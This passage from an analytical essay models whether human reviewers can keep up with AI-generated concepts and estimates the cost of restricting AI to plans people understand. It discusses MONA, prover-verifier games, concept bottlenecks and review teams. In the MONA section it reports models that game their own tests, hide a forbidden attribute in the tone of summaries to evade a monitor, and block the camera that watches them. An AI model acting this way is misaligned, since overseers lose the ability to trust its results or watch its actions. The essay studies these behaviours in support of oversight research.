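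The invented value of N₀ matters as much as u because only their ratio affects the result. With a one-year doubling time, a reviewer who learns 140 concepts a year would keep up for 6.5 years if N₀ were 10 instead of 100, but would be behind from the start if it were 1,000.

The table also overstates how long reviewers can keep up, because it assumes they can build a lead by learning concepts before any AI system has found them. If they can learn only concepts that already exist, a backlog begins as soon as new ones arrive faster than they can learn them. With a one-year doubling time, this happens after 1.0 years for a reviewer who learns 140 concepts a year and after 4.3 years for one who learns 1,400. With a four-month doubling time, it happens after about 11 months for the faster reviewer.

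After that, the share of necessary concepts that the reviewer knows shrinks quickly. With a one-year doubling time, a reviewer who learns 140 concepts a year knows 700 of 3,100 new concepts after five years and 1,400 of 102,300 after ten.

*Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, similarly argues that brain implants are far from loading knowledge into people faster than reading does, and that any such gain would be small compared with what AI systems could do. The model supports the general point, since no fixed improvement in u can keep up with exponential growth indefinitely, but it gives no reason to think that the number of concepts grows exponentially.

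### Changing the assumptions

The table below replaces the exponential assumption or adjusts it, one change at a time.

| Assumption | Effect in the model | Can reviewers keep up indefinitely? |
|---|---|---|
| Needed concepts grow linearly | N(t) = a·t | Yes, if u is at least a and they remember what they learn |
| Needed concepts level off | N(t) approaches a ceiling | Yes in the end, perhaps after decades |
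| A fixed share s overlaps with known concepts | N(t) shrinks by the factor 1 − s | No |
| Chains of prerequisites keep lengthening | Uptake falls to u / (1 + m·t) | No |

**Linear growth.** If the best models gain 14 points a year on the Epoch index, a reviewer who learns 140 concepts a year can keep up indefinitely as long as each point adds no more than ten new concepts. At 16.4 points a year, the limit is about 8.5. Forgetting can still leave the reviewer behind, because it limits them to about 470 concepts at a time. If plans need 100 new concepts a year, then soon after the third year they would require more than the reviewer remembers, unless the work keeps old concepts fresh or new plans stop using them.

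Growth in new concepts may level off if a field contains only so many useful ideas. Suppose the number of new concepts stops growing at 5,000. A reviewer who learns 140 a year would need almost 36 years to learn them all. A reviewer who learned ten times as fast would never fall behind with a one-year doubling time, because growth would stop before the 6.5 years it would otherwise take to fall behind. With a four-month doubling time, the same reviewer would fall behind after 1.5 years and catch up after 3.6. But reviewers can't count on such a ceiling. METR sees no sign that growth in time horizons is slowing, and notes that the early part of a levelling curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

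Reviewers will already know many of the concepts behind a new plan. If they always know 90% of them, N₀ falls from 100 to 10, which helps exactly as much as learning concepts ten times as fast. Reviewers can then keep up for a few more years, but they still fall behind.

Overlap that increases over time helps more. If the number of new concepts grows only as the square root of capability, it takes twice as long to double. With capability doubling every four months, the number of new concepts doubles every eight, and the reviewer who can learn 140 concepts a year stays ahead for about half a year instead of starting behind. Reviewers can keep up indefinitely only if overlap increases enough that each doubling of capability brings a fixed number of new concepts. The total then grows linearly over time, and at three doublings a year, this reviewer can keep up with at most 46 new concepts per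 doubling.

If the average chain of missing prerequisites grows by one concept a year (m = 1), the reviewer can use 140 × ln(1 + t) new concepts after t years. That is about 340 after ten years, instead of 1,400. Plans that need just 50 new concepts a year would get ahead of the reviewer after five years.

Chains of prerequisite concepts are less of a problem for reviewers who stay up to date. If they learned last year's concepts, this year's may be only one step away, however long the whole chain is. A reviewer who falls behind must also learn the concepts they missed, which leaves less time for new ones. A short pause in training could therefore leave a reviewer permanently behind, even if they could have kept up by studying steadily.

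### How other models treat the same bottleneck

Published models of AI progress rarely include human understanding as a quantity. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) come close in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* with the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets, but they give no equation for it. They expect automated research to produce more work for people to review, and note that its results may be harder to understand, for example because they use new mathematics. Both changes would widen the gap.

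Chan and colleagues also allow the gap to shrink, which the simple model does not. AI systems that make fewer mistakes need less oversight, and AI tools could help people review more. They add that companies may be able to oversee their research but choose not to because of the cost. H(t) is therefore the most that reviewers could contribute, and they may contribute much less.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies a similarly structured model to agreements between rival countries to pause AI development. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, while safety knowledge accumulates at a constant rate for a given effort. Each unit of safety knowledge cuts the danger of every later AI system by the same proportion. In the main example, a year of safety research reduces the danger to about 36% of what it would have been.

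This assumption about linear learning is much more hopeful than the reviewer model's, in which learning one concept removes one concept from the backlog. Suppose a year of study worked as well for reviewers as it does in Gan's example, cutting the number of unfamiliar concepts in all later plans to 36% of what it would otherwise be. If needed concepts doubled every year, the number still unfamiliar would fall by 28% a year, because 2 × 0.36 is 0.72. If needed concepts doubled every four months, the number still unfamiliar would nearly triple each year. It would stay constant if they doubled about every eight months. Gan's figure comes from an invented scenario about danger, so eight months is not a forecast, but the calculation shows that people can keep up with exponential growth if what they learn is general enough to help with every later plan.

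### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers could avoid needing a capability scale by counting the new concepts that appear each year. The model needs only the number of concepts at each date, so researchers don't have to decide whether an AI system is "twice as capable" as the last one. Schut and colleagues already have a method for finding concepts that are present in a late version of AlphaZero but absent from human games. If researchers applied it to the best chess or Go program of each year, a rising count of new concepts would point to exponential growth, a level count to linear growth, and a count that falls towards zero to a ceiling.

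Schut and colleagues look for concepts in a particular network, so a new program with a different design could produce a different count for reasons unrelated to chess. Researchers would also have to search each program equally hard to make the counts comparable. Chess itself may be unusual, because its rules never change, while a field such as medicine keeps acquiring new instruments and problems.

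Teaching experiments could test whether machine concepts overlap and whether the chains of prerequisites between them are getting longer. Two concepts overlap if learning one helps grandmasters solve puzzles based on the other. The chains are getting longer if grandmasters need more practice to learn concepts from each newer program, but not when they are taught the older concepts first. Both experiments would need a control group, which the AlphaZero study lacked.

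Outside games, companies could record why reviewers fail to understand a plan. Chan and colleagues suggest checking afterwards how well oversight worked, but a falling success rate alone wouldn't show whether reviewers had too many plans to read or lacked the concepts to follow them. Companies could distinguish these causes by giving some reviewers unlimited time on a random sample of plans. If those reviewers still failed to understand a growing share of the plans each year, a lack of concepts would be the more likely cause.

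This research would be cheap by the standards of AI testing. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' work and easily cost more than a million dollars. The AlphaZero study took about 20 hours of grandmasters' time for 13 concepts, so a study ten times as large would take about 200 hours.

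## What it costs to restrict AI to plans that people understand

Reviewers who fall behind have to reject plans they don't understand, and the damage depends on how much better those plans are than the best one they do understand. Lacking one concept could therefore do more damage than lacking a thousand, if the only excellent plan depends on that one concept and the best plan that avoids the thousand is almost as good as the best plan overall.

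### Defining the cost

Let P be all the plans an AI system can offer for a task, including the option of doing nothing, and let V(p) be the value of the results if someone carries out plan p. As before, C(p) is the set of concepts that the plan depends on and H is the set that the reviewer has. Then

restriction cost = max V(p) over all plans in P − max V(p) over the plans in P with C(p) ⊆ H

In the Qc1 position, the loss from this restriction is AlphaZero's expected score after moving the queen minus its expected score after the best move that the reviewer understands.

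The value lost to this restriction can't be negative if V measures what people actually want. In practice, AI systems and their reviewers have only estimates of V, and a bad plan may get a high estimate by exploiting a flaw in the measurement. Blocking such a plan is a gain, but an experiment that uses only the estimates will record it as a loss.

### How a few missing concepts exclude most plans

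Suppose a reviewer knows a share c of the concepts in a field, and each plan uses k concepts that occur independently. The reviewer then knows every concept needed for a share cᵏ of the plans. If c = 0.9, this share is about 35% for plans that use ten concepts and about 4% for plans that use thirty. To understand half of the thirty-concept plans, the reviewer would need to know almost 98% of the concepts.

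Real concepts don't occur independently. Someone who has never studied a topic lacks most of its concepts, and those concepts tend to appear in the same plans, which leaves more of the other plans fully familiar. In the extreme case, all the unfamiliar concepts appear in the same tenth of the plans, and the reviewer understands the other 90%. But if every ten-concept plan contains exactly one unfamiliar concept, the reviewer doesn't understand any of the plans, despite knowing 90% of the concepts in each. AI plans might well look like this if the advantage of each comes from one new trick.

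### Why excluding most plans may still cost little

A reviewer needs only one good plan, so only the best remaining plan matters. If the values of plans follow a normal distribution, the value of the best of n plans grows very slowly, roughly as √(2 ln n). The best of 1,000 plans averages about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 42 averages about 2.2.

For example, suppose the average plan for a factory yields 100 machines a day, with a standard deviation of 20. The best of 1,000 plans would yield about 165 machines a day, and the best of the 42 that the reviewer understands would yield about 144. Restricting the AI to those 42 would exclude 96% of the plans and reduce output by 13%.

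This assumes that unfamiliar plans are neither better nor worse than familiar ones. The last two rows of the table below drop that assumption. All values are averages for 1,000 plans, in standard deviations above the mean of the familiar plans.

| Situation | Plans understood | Best plan | Best understood plan | Restriction cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten concepts per plan | 349 | 3.24 | 2.93 | 0.31 |
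| Thirty concepts per plan | 42 | 3.24 | 2.18 | 1.06 |
| Thirty concepts, unfamiliar plans better by one standard deviation | 42 | 4.23 | 2.18 | 2.05 |
| Thirty concepts, unfamiliar plans worse by one standard deviation | 42 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 0.26 |

The change in the value of unfamiliar Go moves after AlphaGo suggests that either of the last two rows could be realistic. In a well-studied field, people may also have already found most of the good plans that use familiar ideas, which is a reason to expect AI systems' best plans to be unfamiliar.

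The loss also depends on how the plans' values are distributed. Among patents and start-up companies, a few are worth more than all the rest together. Suppose plans are similarly skewed, with the share worth more than v proportional to 1/v². The best of 42 plans is then worth, on average, only about a fifth as much as the best of 1,000. The rule that reduced the factory's output by 13% would reduce an investor's return by about 80%.

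Arithmetic can't show which of these cases is typical. Researchers have measured how much is lost under several restrictions that resemble the rule, mostly for other purposes.

### Robots that do what people expect

A robot often knows things about its task that the person supervising it doesn't, so its best plan may look wasteful or absurd. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, consider two ways to deal with this. The robot can follow a plan that makes sense given what the person believes, which they call an explicable plan. Or it can keep its own plan and correct the person's beliefs until the plan makes sense. Their program looks for the plan π and explanation E that minimise

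|E| + α × |cost(π) − cost*|

Here |E| is the number of facts the robot has to explain, cost* is the cost of the robot's best plan, and α sets how much the robot's extra effort counts. The chosen plan must also be the best one according to the person's corrected beliefs. The difference between its cost and cost* is the restriction cost, measured in effort instead of results.

In one example, an upgrade lets a Mars rover carry all its samples at once, but a Martian watching it knows only the old rover. Once in position, the rover needs just one action to photograph its target. For its plan to make sense to the Martian, it would first have to collect a soil sample, report on it, empty its store, collect a rock sample and report on that.

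Chakraborti and Sreedharan's group then asked 27 people to supervise a simulated rescue robot in a damaged building, using a map from before the disaster. The robot's best plans cost an average of 5.5 and needed 2.5 facts of explanation. Compromise plans cost 8.5 and needed one fact. Plans that fitted the old map cost 16, almost three times as much as the best ones, and came with no explanation. These averages come from different sets of maps, so part of the gap may reflect harder maps. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) notes that explicable plans, which fit a person's beliefs, may be infeasible for the robot, as when rubble blocks the corridor that everyone expects it to use.

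The experiment resembles the rule in that the robot gives up a better plan because a person wouldn't see why it is better. But the supervisors lacked facts rather than concepts, and a robot can report a blocked corridor in one line, while a grandmaster may need hours of practice to learn a concept from AlphaZero. Also, an explicable plan has to be the one the person would have chosen, whereas the rule allows a surprising plan if the reviewer can see why it works. Even explicable plans didn't guarantee understanding, since participants asked for explanations of them about a third of the time.

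Explaining carried a much smaller penalty in these examples, but working out what to explain became slow as the robot's and the person's beliefs diverged. Chakraborti and colleagues' program took at most 45 seconds to find the best combination of plan and explanation when the two disagreed on two points, and up to 93 minutes when they disagreed on ten. A survey of the field, *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), describes a shortcut that guarantees an explicable plan but may include more explanation than necessary.

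### Classifiers limited to human concepts

Research on image recognition comes closer to restricting the concepts themselves. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built classifiers in two parts. The first part scores an image on a list of concepts that people have named, such as wing colour or beak shape. The second part receives only those scores and predicts the answer from them. Anything else the system detects in the image should be lost at this bottleneck.

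The researchers tested this on 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with a list of 112 attributes. An ordinary classifier named the wrong species 17.5% of the time. With the bottleneck, the error rate rose to about 24% when the researchers trained the two parts separately, and to 19.9% when they trained them together. On knee x-rays, where the task was to grade arthritis and the bottleneck used ten clinical features, the bottleneck model's typical error was 0.418 of a grade, slightly less than the ordinary model's 0.441.

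The results probably differ because radiologists use those same ten features to decide the grade, so the features capture nearly everything that determines the right answer. A bird's species, by contrast, doesn't depend on which attributes someone chose to list. By analogy, restricting AI to plans that people understand should reduce performance least where human concepts define success, as in applying a tax code, and more where success depends on facts about nature.

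The bird result probably understates the cost. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, re-examined bottleneck models on the same photographs. Koh and colleagues had given every bird of a species the same attribute labels, even if a photograph showed only its head. A model that recognises the species can therefore get all the attributes right without detecting them. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on what annotators had seen in each photograph, the best one named the right species only 37.5% of the time, compared with the more than 70% reported for widely used bottleneck models.

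The auditors traced much of the difference to information that leaked through the concept scores. The score for "curved beak", for example, could depend on how the whole bird looked. To test this, they had the model compute each score only from small patches of the image. The accuracy that another program could reach using the scores then fell from 72% to 43%. Even so, scores for the body, wings and tail often relied on the bird's head.

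The true loss of accuracy for bird classification is therefore probably larger than the two to seven percentage points that Koh and colleagues measured. It is hard to say how much larger. Subtracting 37.5% from the ordinary classifier's 82.5% gives 45 points, but that is probably far too high, because a single annotator labelled each photograph, with many errors, and yes-or-no labels leave out differences of degree that a good model can detect.

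*Concept Embedding Models* (2022) reports that a later design overcomes the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when the list of concepts is incomplete. But Saralajew and colleagues found that the predictions of such models partly bypass the visible concept scores, and that the scores barely change when someone covers the part of a bird they describe. *Clarity* (2026) likewise argues that modern bottleneck models can reach high accuracy by drifting from the correct meanings of their concepts. A reviewer who approves a prediction because of the label "curved beak" would then be approving a different reason from the one the model used.

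Letting software choose the concepts can also close the gap. *AnyBottle* (2026) reports matching or beating unrestricted models on six sets of images without any hand-labelled concepts. On three of the simpler sets, it reached 90% of its full accuracy with 27 or fewer concepts. This is encouraging because reviewers would have only a short list to learn. But accuracy alone can't show that people would understand those concepts, or that each concept's score measures what its name suggests.

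*When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026), a smaller study, measures the effect of such a restriction on models that judge how much pain a sheep is in from its face. It uses kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1. A model that had to decide from eight named signs scored 0.524, while two models without that limit scored 0.578 and 0.609. These gaps are only about as large as the variation between test runs.

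These systems all classify images rather than make plans. Their designers also limited them to a short list of concepts chosen in advance, while a human reviewer knows thousands and can combine them freely. The bird and sheep results may therefore overstate how much performance an AI would lose if it could use every concept people know but no others.

### Answers that a weaker judge can check

Sometimes the restriction affects only how an AI system presents its answer. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large language model at OpenAI to solve school mathematics problems. When they rewarded it only for correct answers, it became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

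The researchers then added a much smaller model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The large model, or prover, alternated between two roles, earning rewards in the first for correct solutions that convinced the verifier and in the second for incorrect solutions that did. The verifier learned to spot the misleading solutions, and people found solutions from the first role about as easy to judge as the original model's. But the prover was less accurate than the model rewarded only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put it at 20 percentage points, with 60% accuracy instead of 80%.

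Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their figure was too pessimistic, because they had made one model find the answer and explain it in the same text. Kim and Lee instead trained one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions so that a verifier could check them. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and 56.9% of the rewritten solutions were correct. A model trained roughly the way Kirchner and colleagues trained theirs got 22.3%. Kim and Lee acknowledge that it may have done badly partly because it couldn't reason before writing its solution. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

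Restricting AI to plans that people understand may therefore sacrifice very little when the only problem is a confusing presentation. The evidence from school mathematics doesn't directly test this restriction, because the verifier only has to judge whether an answer is correct, and adult reviewers already know the concepts involved. A rewriting model can clarify a muddled solution, but if the solution depends on an unfamiliar concept, the model has to teach the concept or find another solution.

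### Approval one step at a time

The proposal closest to the rule is Google DeepMind's MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compares the strategies that experts can understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Other researchers try to widen the spotlight, while MONA is meant to keep the AI system inside it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the total reward from a whole task. If an odd first move leads to a large reward ten moves later, training strengthens the odd move, whether or not anyone understands it. MONA rewards each step separately:

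reward for a step = immediate reward + the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later

The estimate must not depend on what happens afterwards. An agent can still learn long plans this way, but only if the overseer can see in advance that each step is useful.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small settings that each offered a way to cheat. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass. When trained with MONA, it earned a lower recorded reward but wrote code that did better on hidden, high-quality tests.

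In another setting, the model summarised loan applications and then decided on them from its own summaries. The researchers set up the task so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model was not supposed to use nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, using gloomier wording for applicants it would then reject. The MONA model scored lower, at about the best level possible without using nationality.

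The restriction lowered the recorded rewards in both cases, but it did no harm to what the designers wanted, and in the programming task it helped. Blocking the plan with the highest estimate is a gain when the recorded rewards differ from the designers' goals in this way.

The experiments don't measure the loss from giving up a brilliant plan, because none of the settings contained one. Farquhar and colleagues accept that there may be such a loss, and say that AlphaGo's move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" for an agent trained with MONA to reach, because the move's purpose surprised people. They don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose failures people could still usually detect and correct.

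The third setting, a simple grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole, does show one drawback. The agent performed the task less reliably when the researchers made the overseer's estimates less accurate. Letting the agent plan several steps ahead on its own improved its performance, but also made it more likely to block the camera monitoring it and collect the reward twice.

How closely MONA matches the rule depends on how the overseer gives approval. In the strictest version that Farquhar and colleagues describe, the overseer approves a step only if it would help them complete the task themselves. The researchers expect that the right choice will usually be a version in which the overseer predicts how useful a step will be to the agent. This is looser than the rule, because a person can have good grounds to expect a step to help without understanding every concept behind it. In the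 loosest version, the overseer sees the real outcome before approving, which amounts to ordinary training. The performance lost to the restriction should shrink as the protection weakens, but Farquhar and colleagues leave measuring it to future work.

### Chess players with computers

People and strong programs have played chess as partners since the 1990s. In 1998 Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which each could consult a computer. They tied 3–3, although Kasparov had won 4–0 a month earlier when they played without computers. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had programs. Kasparov later attributed their success to a better method of working with the programs.

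Enthusiasts often cite these results as proof that a person and a machine together beat either alone, which may have been true in 2005. Programs have improved by hundreds of rating points since then, and a person probably no longer adds much at normal playing speeds. In correspondence chess, where players may spend days on a move with a program's help, the great majority of top games now end in draws.

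The partnerships are also weak evidence of how much the restriction would weaken play, because nothing stopped the players from making moves they didn't understand. A proper test would pit a program whose moves need a grandmaster's approval against an identical program that plays freely. Nobody seems to have run such a match. The score would convert directly to a rating difference. For example, the restricted program would score about 36% if needing approval lowered its rating by 100 points.

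The restricted program might do better than that. A grandmaster who rejects Qc1 loses the advantage in that position, but many chess positions offer several moves that preserve a draw. When neither side can achieve more than a draw, blocking a brilliant plan may not worsen the result.

### Whether the cost grows

The restriction cost could grow if AI systems start to use new concepts faster than reviewers learn them, as in the exponential growth model, because the share of concepts that reviewers know would fall. If that share fell from 90% to 80%, a reviewer would understand only about one in 800 plans that use thirty concepts. Out of 1,000 plans, one or two would remain, and the restriction cost would rise from about one standard deviation to about three. Longer plans would have a similar effect. If plans used sixty concepts instead of thirty, a reviewer who still knew 90% of the concepts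 would understand about two plans in 1,000, and the restriction cost would be about 2.7 standard deviations.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a more drastic argument in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. The argument concerns what he calls pivotal acts, actions powerful enough to stop anyone else from later building a catastrophically dangerous AI. If people can't already perform such an act, he reasons, an AI system's plan for it must use something about the world that they don't know, so they can't work out all the plan's effects from their own knowledge. He concludes that no output of an advanced AI system is both safe for people to check and powerful enough to matter.

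The argument assumes that a plan has value only if it reaches a threshold. Suppose a goal requires a plan at least three standard deviations above the mean. A set of 1,000 plans contains such a plan about 74% of the time, while the 42 that the reviewer understands contain one only about 6% of the time, even though the average result differs by just one standard deviation.

The weak point in this argument is the inference that people can't check what they don't already know. Paul Christiano, a researcher who has worked on AI oversight for many years, replied in June 2022 that checking is much easier than inventing in almost every area of research and development. For example, mathematicians could follow the AI-made disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, although none had found it. Farquhar and colleagues likewise recommend having overseers judge steps they couldn't have found themselves,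 because evaluating a plan is easier than making one.

This reply looks stronger in mathematics than it does for plans to change the world, whose effects depend on facts that aren't in the plan. A planner that wanted to deceive its reviewers could leave out the facts that matter. Yudkowsky is right that nobody can trace every effect of such a plan, but nobody can do that for a human government's plans either. Under the rule, the reviewer only has to know why the plan should work and how it could fail. Yudkowsky's conclusion may hold for pivotal acts, but it doesn't follow that checkable plans are all worthless for everything else.

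Many goals have a much lower threshold. If a plan one standard deviation above the mean is good enough, the 42 understood plans almost certainly include one. A hospital that wants shorter waiting times or a city that wants fewer burst pipes may need a competent plan and the staff to carry it out more than a new idea. For such goals, the restriction would make results only slightly worse, however capable AI systems become.

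Better AI systems can also search more thoroughly among plans that people understand. If a system considers a million plans instead of 1,000 and the reviewer still understands 4% of them, the loss from the restriction falls from 1.06 standard deviations to about 0.67. Some important results may be reachable with existing knowledge. Ye's proof of the August result on the zeta function draws on older papers, which suggests that a system limited to human concepts might also have found the result.

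The two effects can occur together. Suppose the system considers a million plans, but the share that the reviewer understands falls from 4% to about 0.12% because plans use more new concepts. The best of the roughly 1,240 plans the reviewer understands averages 3.3 standard deviations above the mean, up from 2.2, so people who follow the rule are better off than before. But they also give up more by following it, about 1.56 standard deviations instead of 1.06.

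Which of these numbers matters depends on the competition. A hospital can be content with plans that improve every year, even if it could have had better ones without the rule. A company or an army whose rivals don't follow the rule has to compare itself with them, and it will be more tempted to drop the rule the more the rule worsens its plans.

### Data that would show a trend

To find out whether the performance loss is growing, researchers would have to impose the same restriction on several generations of AI systems and measure the loss each time. No such series seems to have been published. The studies of birds, robots and school mathematics used different tasks and restrictions, so comparing their results by date would not show whether the loss is growing.

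Bottleneck models provide the closest evidence of how the accuracy loss from this restriction has changed, because researchers have tested them on the same bird photographs for years. The reported loss fell from several percentage points in 2020 to little or nothing in later designs. But Saralajew and colleagues show why these results can't safely be read as progress. A newer model may have closed the gap by letting more information leak past the concepts, which would weaken the restriction.

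Kirchner and colleagues varied the gap in ability between the prover and the verifier, though within one generation of models. Training went similarly when the verifier had between about a sixtieth and a thousandth of the prover's computing power. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. This hints that the penalty for requiring understandable plans could stay flat over a wide range of gaps, then rise sharply once the verifier falls too far behind. The researchers caution that the smallest verifier might have worked with better settings, and a small language model may be a poor stand-in for a person.

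The chess match in which a grandmaster must approve the program's moves would provide a cleaner series of measurements. Researchers could repeat it with the best program of each year, the same group of grandmasters and a fixed time for each decision. They would have to start games from unbalanced positions, as organisers of computer tournaments already do, because otherwise nearly every game might be a draw. A growing gap in rating points between the unrestricted and restricted programs would show that the restriction reduces performance more over time, at least in chess.

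Outside games, it is hard to measure what is lost by restricting AI to plans that people understand, mainly because nobody sees the results of a plan that a reviewer has rejected. For tasks that can be simulated, such as running a warehouse or a power grid, researchers could have reviewers mark which plans they understand, run all the plans in the simulator and compare the best plan with the best understood one. They would need to check the winning plans by hand, since a plan can win because of a mistake in the simulator.

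## What teams of specialist reviewers can add

A reviewer who knows 90% of the concepts in a field understands only about 4% of the plans that use thirty of them. If a second reviewer also knows 90%, and the two reviewers' gaps are unrelated, together they know 99% of the concepts. Without either learning anything new, they have between them every concept needed for about 74% of the plans.

For a team of n reviewers, the rule becomes

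C(p) ⊆ H₁ ∪ H₂ ∪ … ∪ Hₙ

A plan passes if each concept it depends on is understood by at least one person on the team. A second reviewer with the same training and the same gaps as the first adds almost nothing.

### Dividing the concepts

Ten reviewers who each learn 140 concepts a year could add 1,400 a year to what the team knows, as long as no two learn the same one. But they need some concepts in common to talk to each other. If each spends a fifth of their study time on concepts that all ten learn, the total falls to about 1,150.

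Overlap also protects the team from losing concepts when people leave. A team of ten whose members stay six years on average loses one or two people a year, along with any concepts only they knew. Teaching every concept to two people would prevent most of these losses but halve the number of concepts the team can learn.

Replacement reviewers need training, and good candidates may become scarcer. Chan and colleagues point out that companies may employ fewer researchers as they automate AI research. Those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge of systems and code that they need to spot errors.

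Teams also need someone to assign responsibilities. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as work that organisations assign deliberately and often divide among several people. In its hospital example, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient, a system designer watches for declining accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer can order retraining. Unless the hospital assigns these tasks explicitly, each person may assume that another will catch a fault.

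### How finely to divide the work

Adam Smith thought that the size of the market limits how far people specialise. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argue that the cost of coordinating specialists is often the tighter limit. In their model, the net output per member of a team of n people is

y = B(H, n) − C(n)

Here H is general knowledge, not the set of concepts a reviewer has. B is the benefit of specialising, which rises with H and the team size n. C is the coordination cost per member, which also rises with n. The team is at its best size when one more member would raise B and C by the same amount.

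For example, suppose B is 100√n and each colleague reduces a member's output by 10. Someone working alone produces 100, and output per member peaks at 260 in a team of 25. If each colleague reduces a member's output by 20 instead, output per member peaks at about 145 in a team of six, and a team of 25 produces only 20 per member.

The model also assumes that output depends on the weakest task. This suits plan review, because nine thorough specialists can't make up for a tenth who doesn't understand their part of the plan.

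Becker and Murphy's examples suggest that review teams should divide plans where the parts interact least. Most paediatricians don't specialise in one childhood disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong and would have to take the child to several doctors. Historians choose longer, more self-contained periods because if each studied only a few years, they would constantly need help from colleagues who studied the years before and after.

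*The Demand for Coordination* disputes this account and argues that employees' discretion limits specialisation more than the importance of coordination does. In its model, easier communication often reduces specialisation, because broad roles and frequent discussion work well together. A review team that communicates easily might therefore do better with a few broad experts than with many narrow ones.

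A hierarchy can reduce the amount of discussion. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, describes organisations in which most workers learn to solve the common or easy problems and pass the rest to specialists. The front line saves study time, but every question takes up a specialist's time. In a simple two-level version, one specialist can support

n = 1 / (h × q)

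front-line reviewers, where q is the share of plans they pass on and h is the specialist's time per plan, relative to the time a front-line reviewer spends on one. If each reviewer handles one plan a day and passes on 10%, and the specialist needs half a day for each of those, one specialist can support 20 reviewers. If unfamiliar concepts raise the share to 40%, the same specialist can support only five. The hierarchy therefore becomes more expensive as AI systems use more concepts that front-line reviewers lack.

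Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* reports that early empirical studies support many of the main predictions of such models. Plan review may fit them less well, because reviewers have to notice that they need help. When AlphaZero moves its bishop to g5 and then retreats it to e3, a reviewer could easily mistake the moves for a harmless waste of time and not ask for help.

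### The burden of knowledge

Inventors have long faced a slower version of the reviewers' problem. Jones (2008) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People can study longer, or learn a narrower field and rely on colleagues. *As Science Evolves* expresses the problem as a formula in which someone with time to learn Q of the world's N papers knows a share s = Q/N, which halves every time N doubles.

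Jones looked for these effects in 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. The age at first patent, his measure of training time, rose by 0.66 years per decade among people who first patented between 25 and 35. He measured specialisation by how often solo inventors changed technological field from one patent to the next, and this probability fell by about 6% per decade.

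The figures for team size are the most reliable. Jones could match birth dates to only about 56,000 of 224,000 inventors, and the matched inventors were not a random sample. His measure of specialisation leaves out people who work in teams.

Inventors' average age at first patent was surprisingly similar across fields, at about 29 in 31 of 36 fields. But drug patents had an average of 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. People in fields with more to learn seem to specialise more narrowly and work in larger teams, rather than study for longer.

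In Jones's model, if each specialist covers a share b of a field, a team needs 1/b people, rounded up. Suppose each specialist covers half the field, so two are enough. If the amount of knowledge then doubles and specialists learn 20% more than before, each covers 30% of the field, and the team needs four. This is a minimum, because Jones assumes that forming and running a team takes no resources.

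Teams could also have grown for other reasons, such as cheaper communication. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis tested Jones's theory in 2016 using the collapse of the Soviet Union, which suddenly gave mathematicians elsewhere access to a large body of Soviet work. Teams then grew more in the branches of mathematics where Soviet researchers had been strongest, as the theory predicts.

The LessWrong discussion *against the burden of knowledge* disputes that people must learn all past knowledge before they can contribute. Chemists, for example, don't have to master alchemy first. Reviewers would similarly have less to learn if new concepts replaced old ones. Another commenter asks whether ageing populations explain part of the rise in ages, though Jones's narrow age range makes this less likely in his data.

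Even if Jones is right, professions have adjusted slowly. Patent teams grew by little more than 1% a year, whereas the growth model includes cases where the number of needed concepts doubles every year or even every four months.

### Who understands how the parts interact

A team of specialists can understand every part of a plan without any member understanding how the parts fit together. For example, the plan behind AlphaZero's queen sacrifice depends on a link between two ideas. Two reviewers might each know one of the ideas and still miss the link, because it falls outside both their specialities.

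The same kind of mistake caused NASA to lose the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999. Each team understood its own part of the calculation, but one team's software gave thruster impulses in pound-force seconds and another team's software treated them as newton seconds.

A team of n specialists has n(n − 1)/2 pairwise boundaries between specialities, so ten specialists have 45 and twenty have 190. If a team has a 95% chance of understanding each of 45 boundaries, independently of the others, the chance that it understands them all is 10%. At 99% per boundary, it is 64%. Most plans won't involve every boundary, but some will involve interactions among three or more specialities.

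Requiring every specialist to approve also blocks more good plans. If each of ten specialists independently rejects 5% of good plans by mistake, the team blocks about 40% of them.

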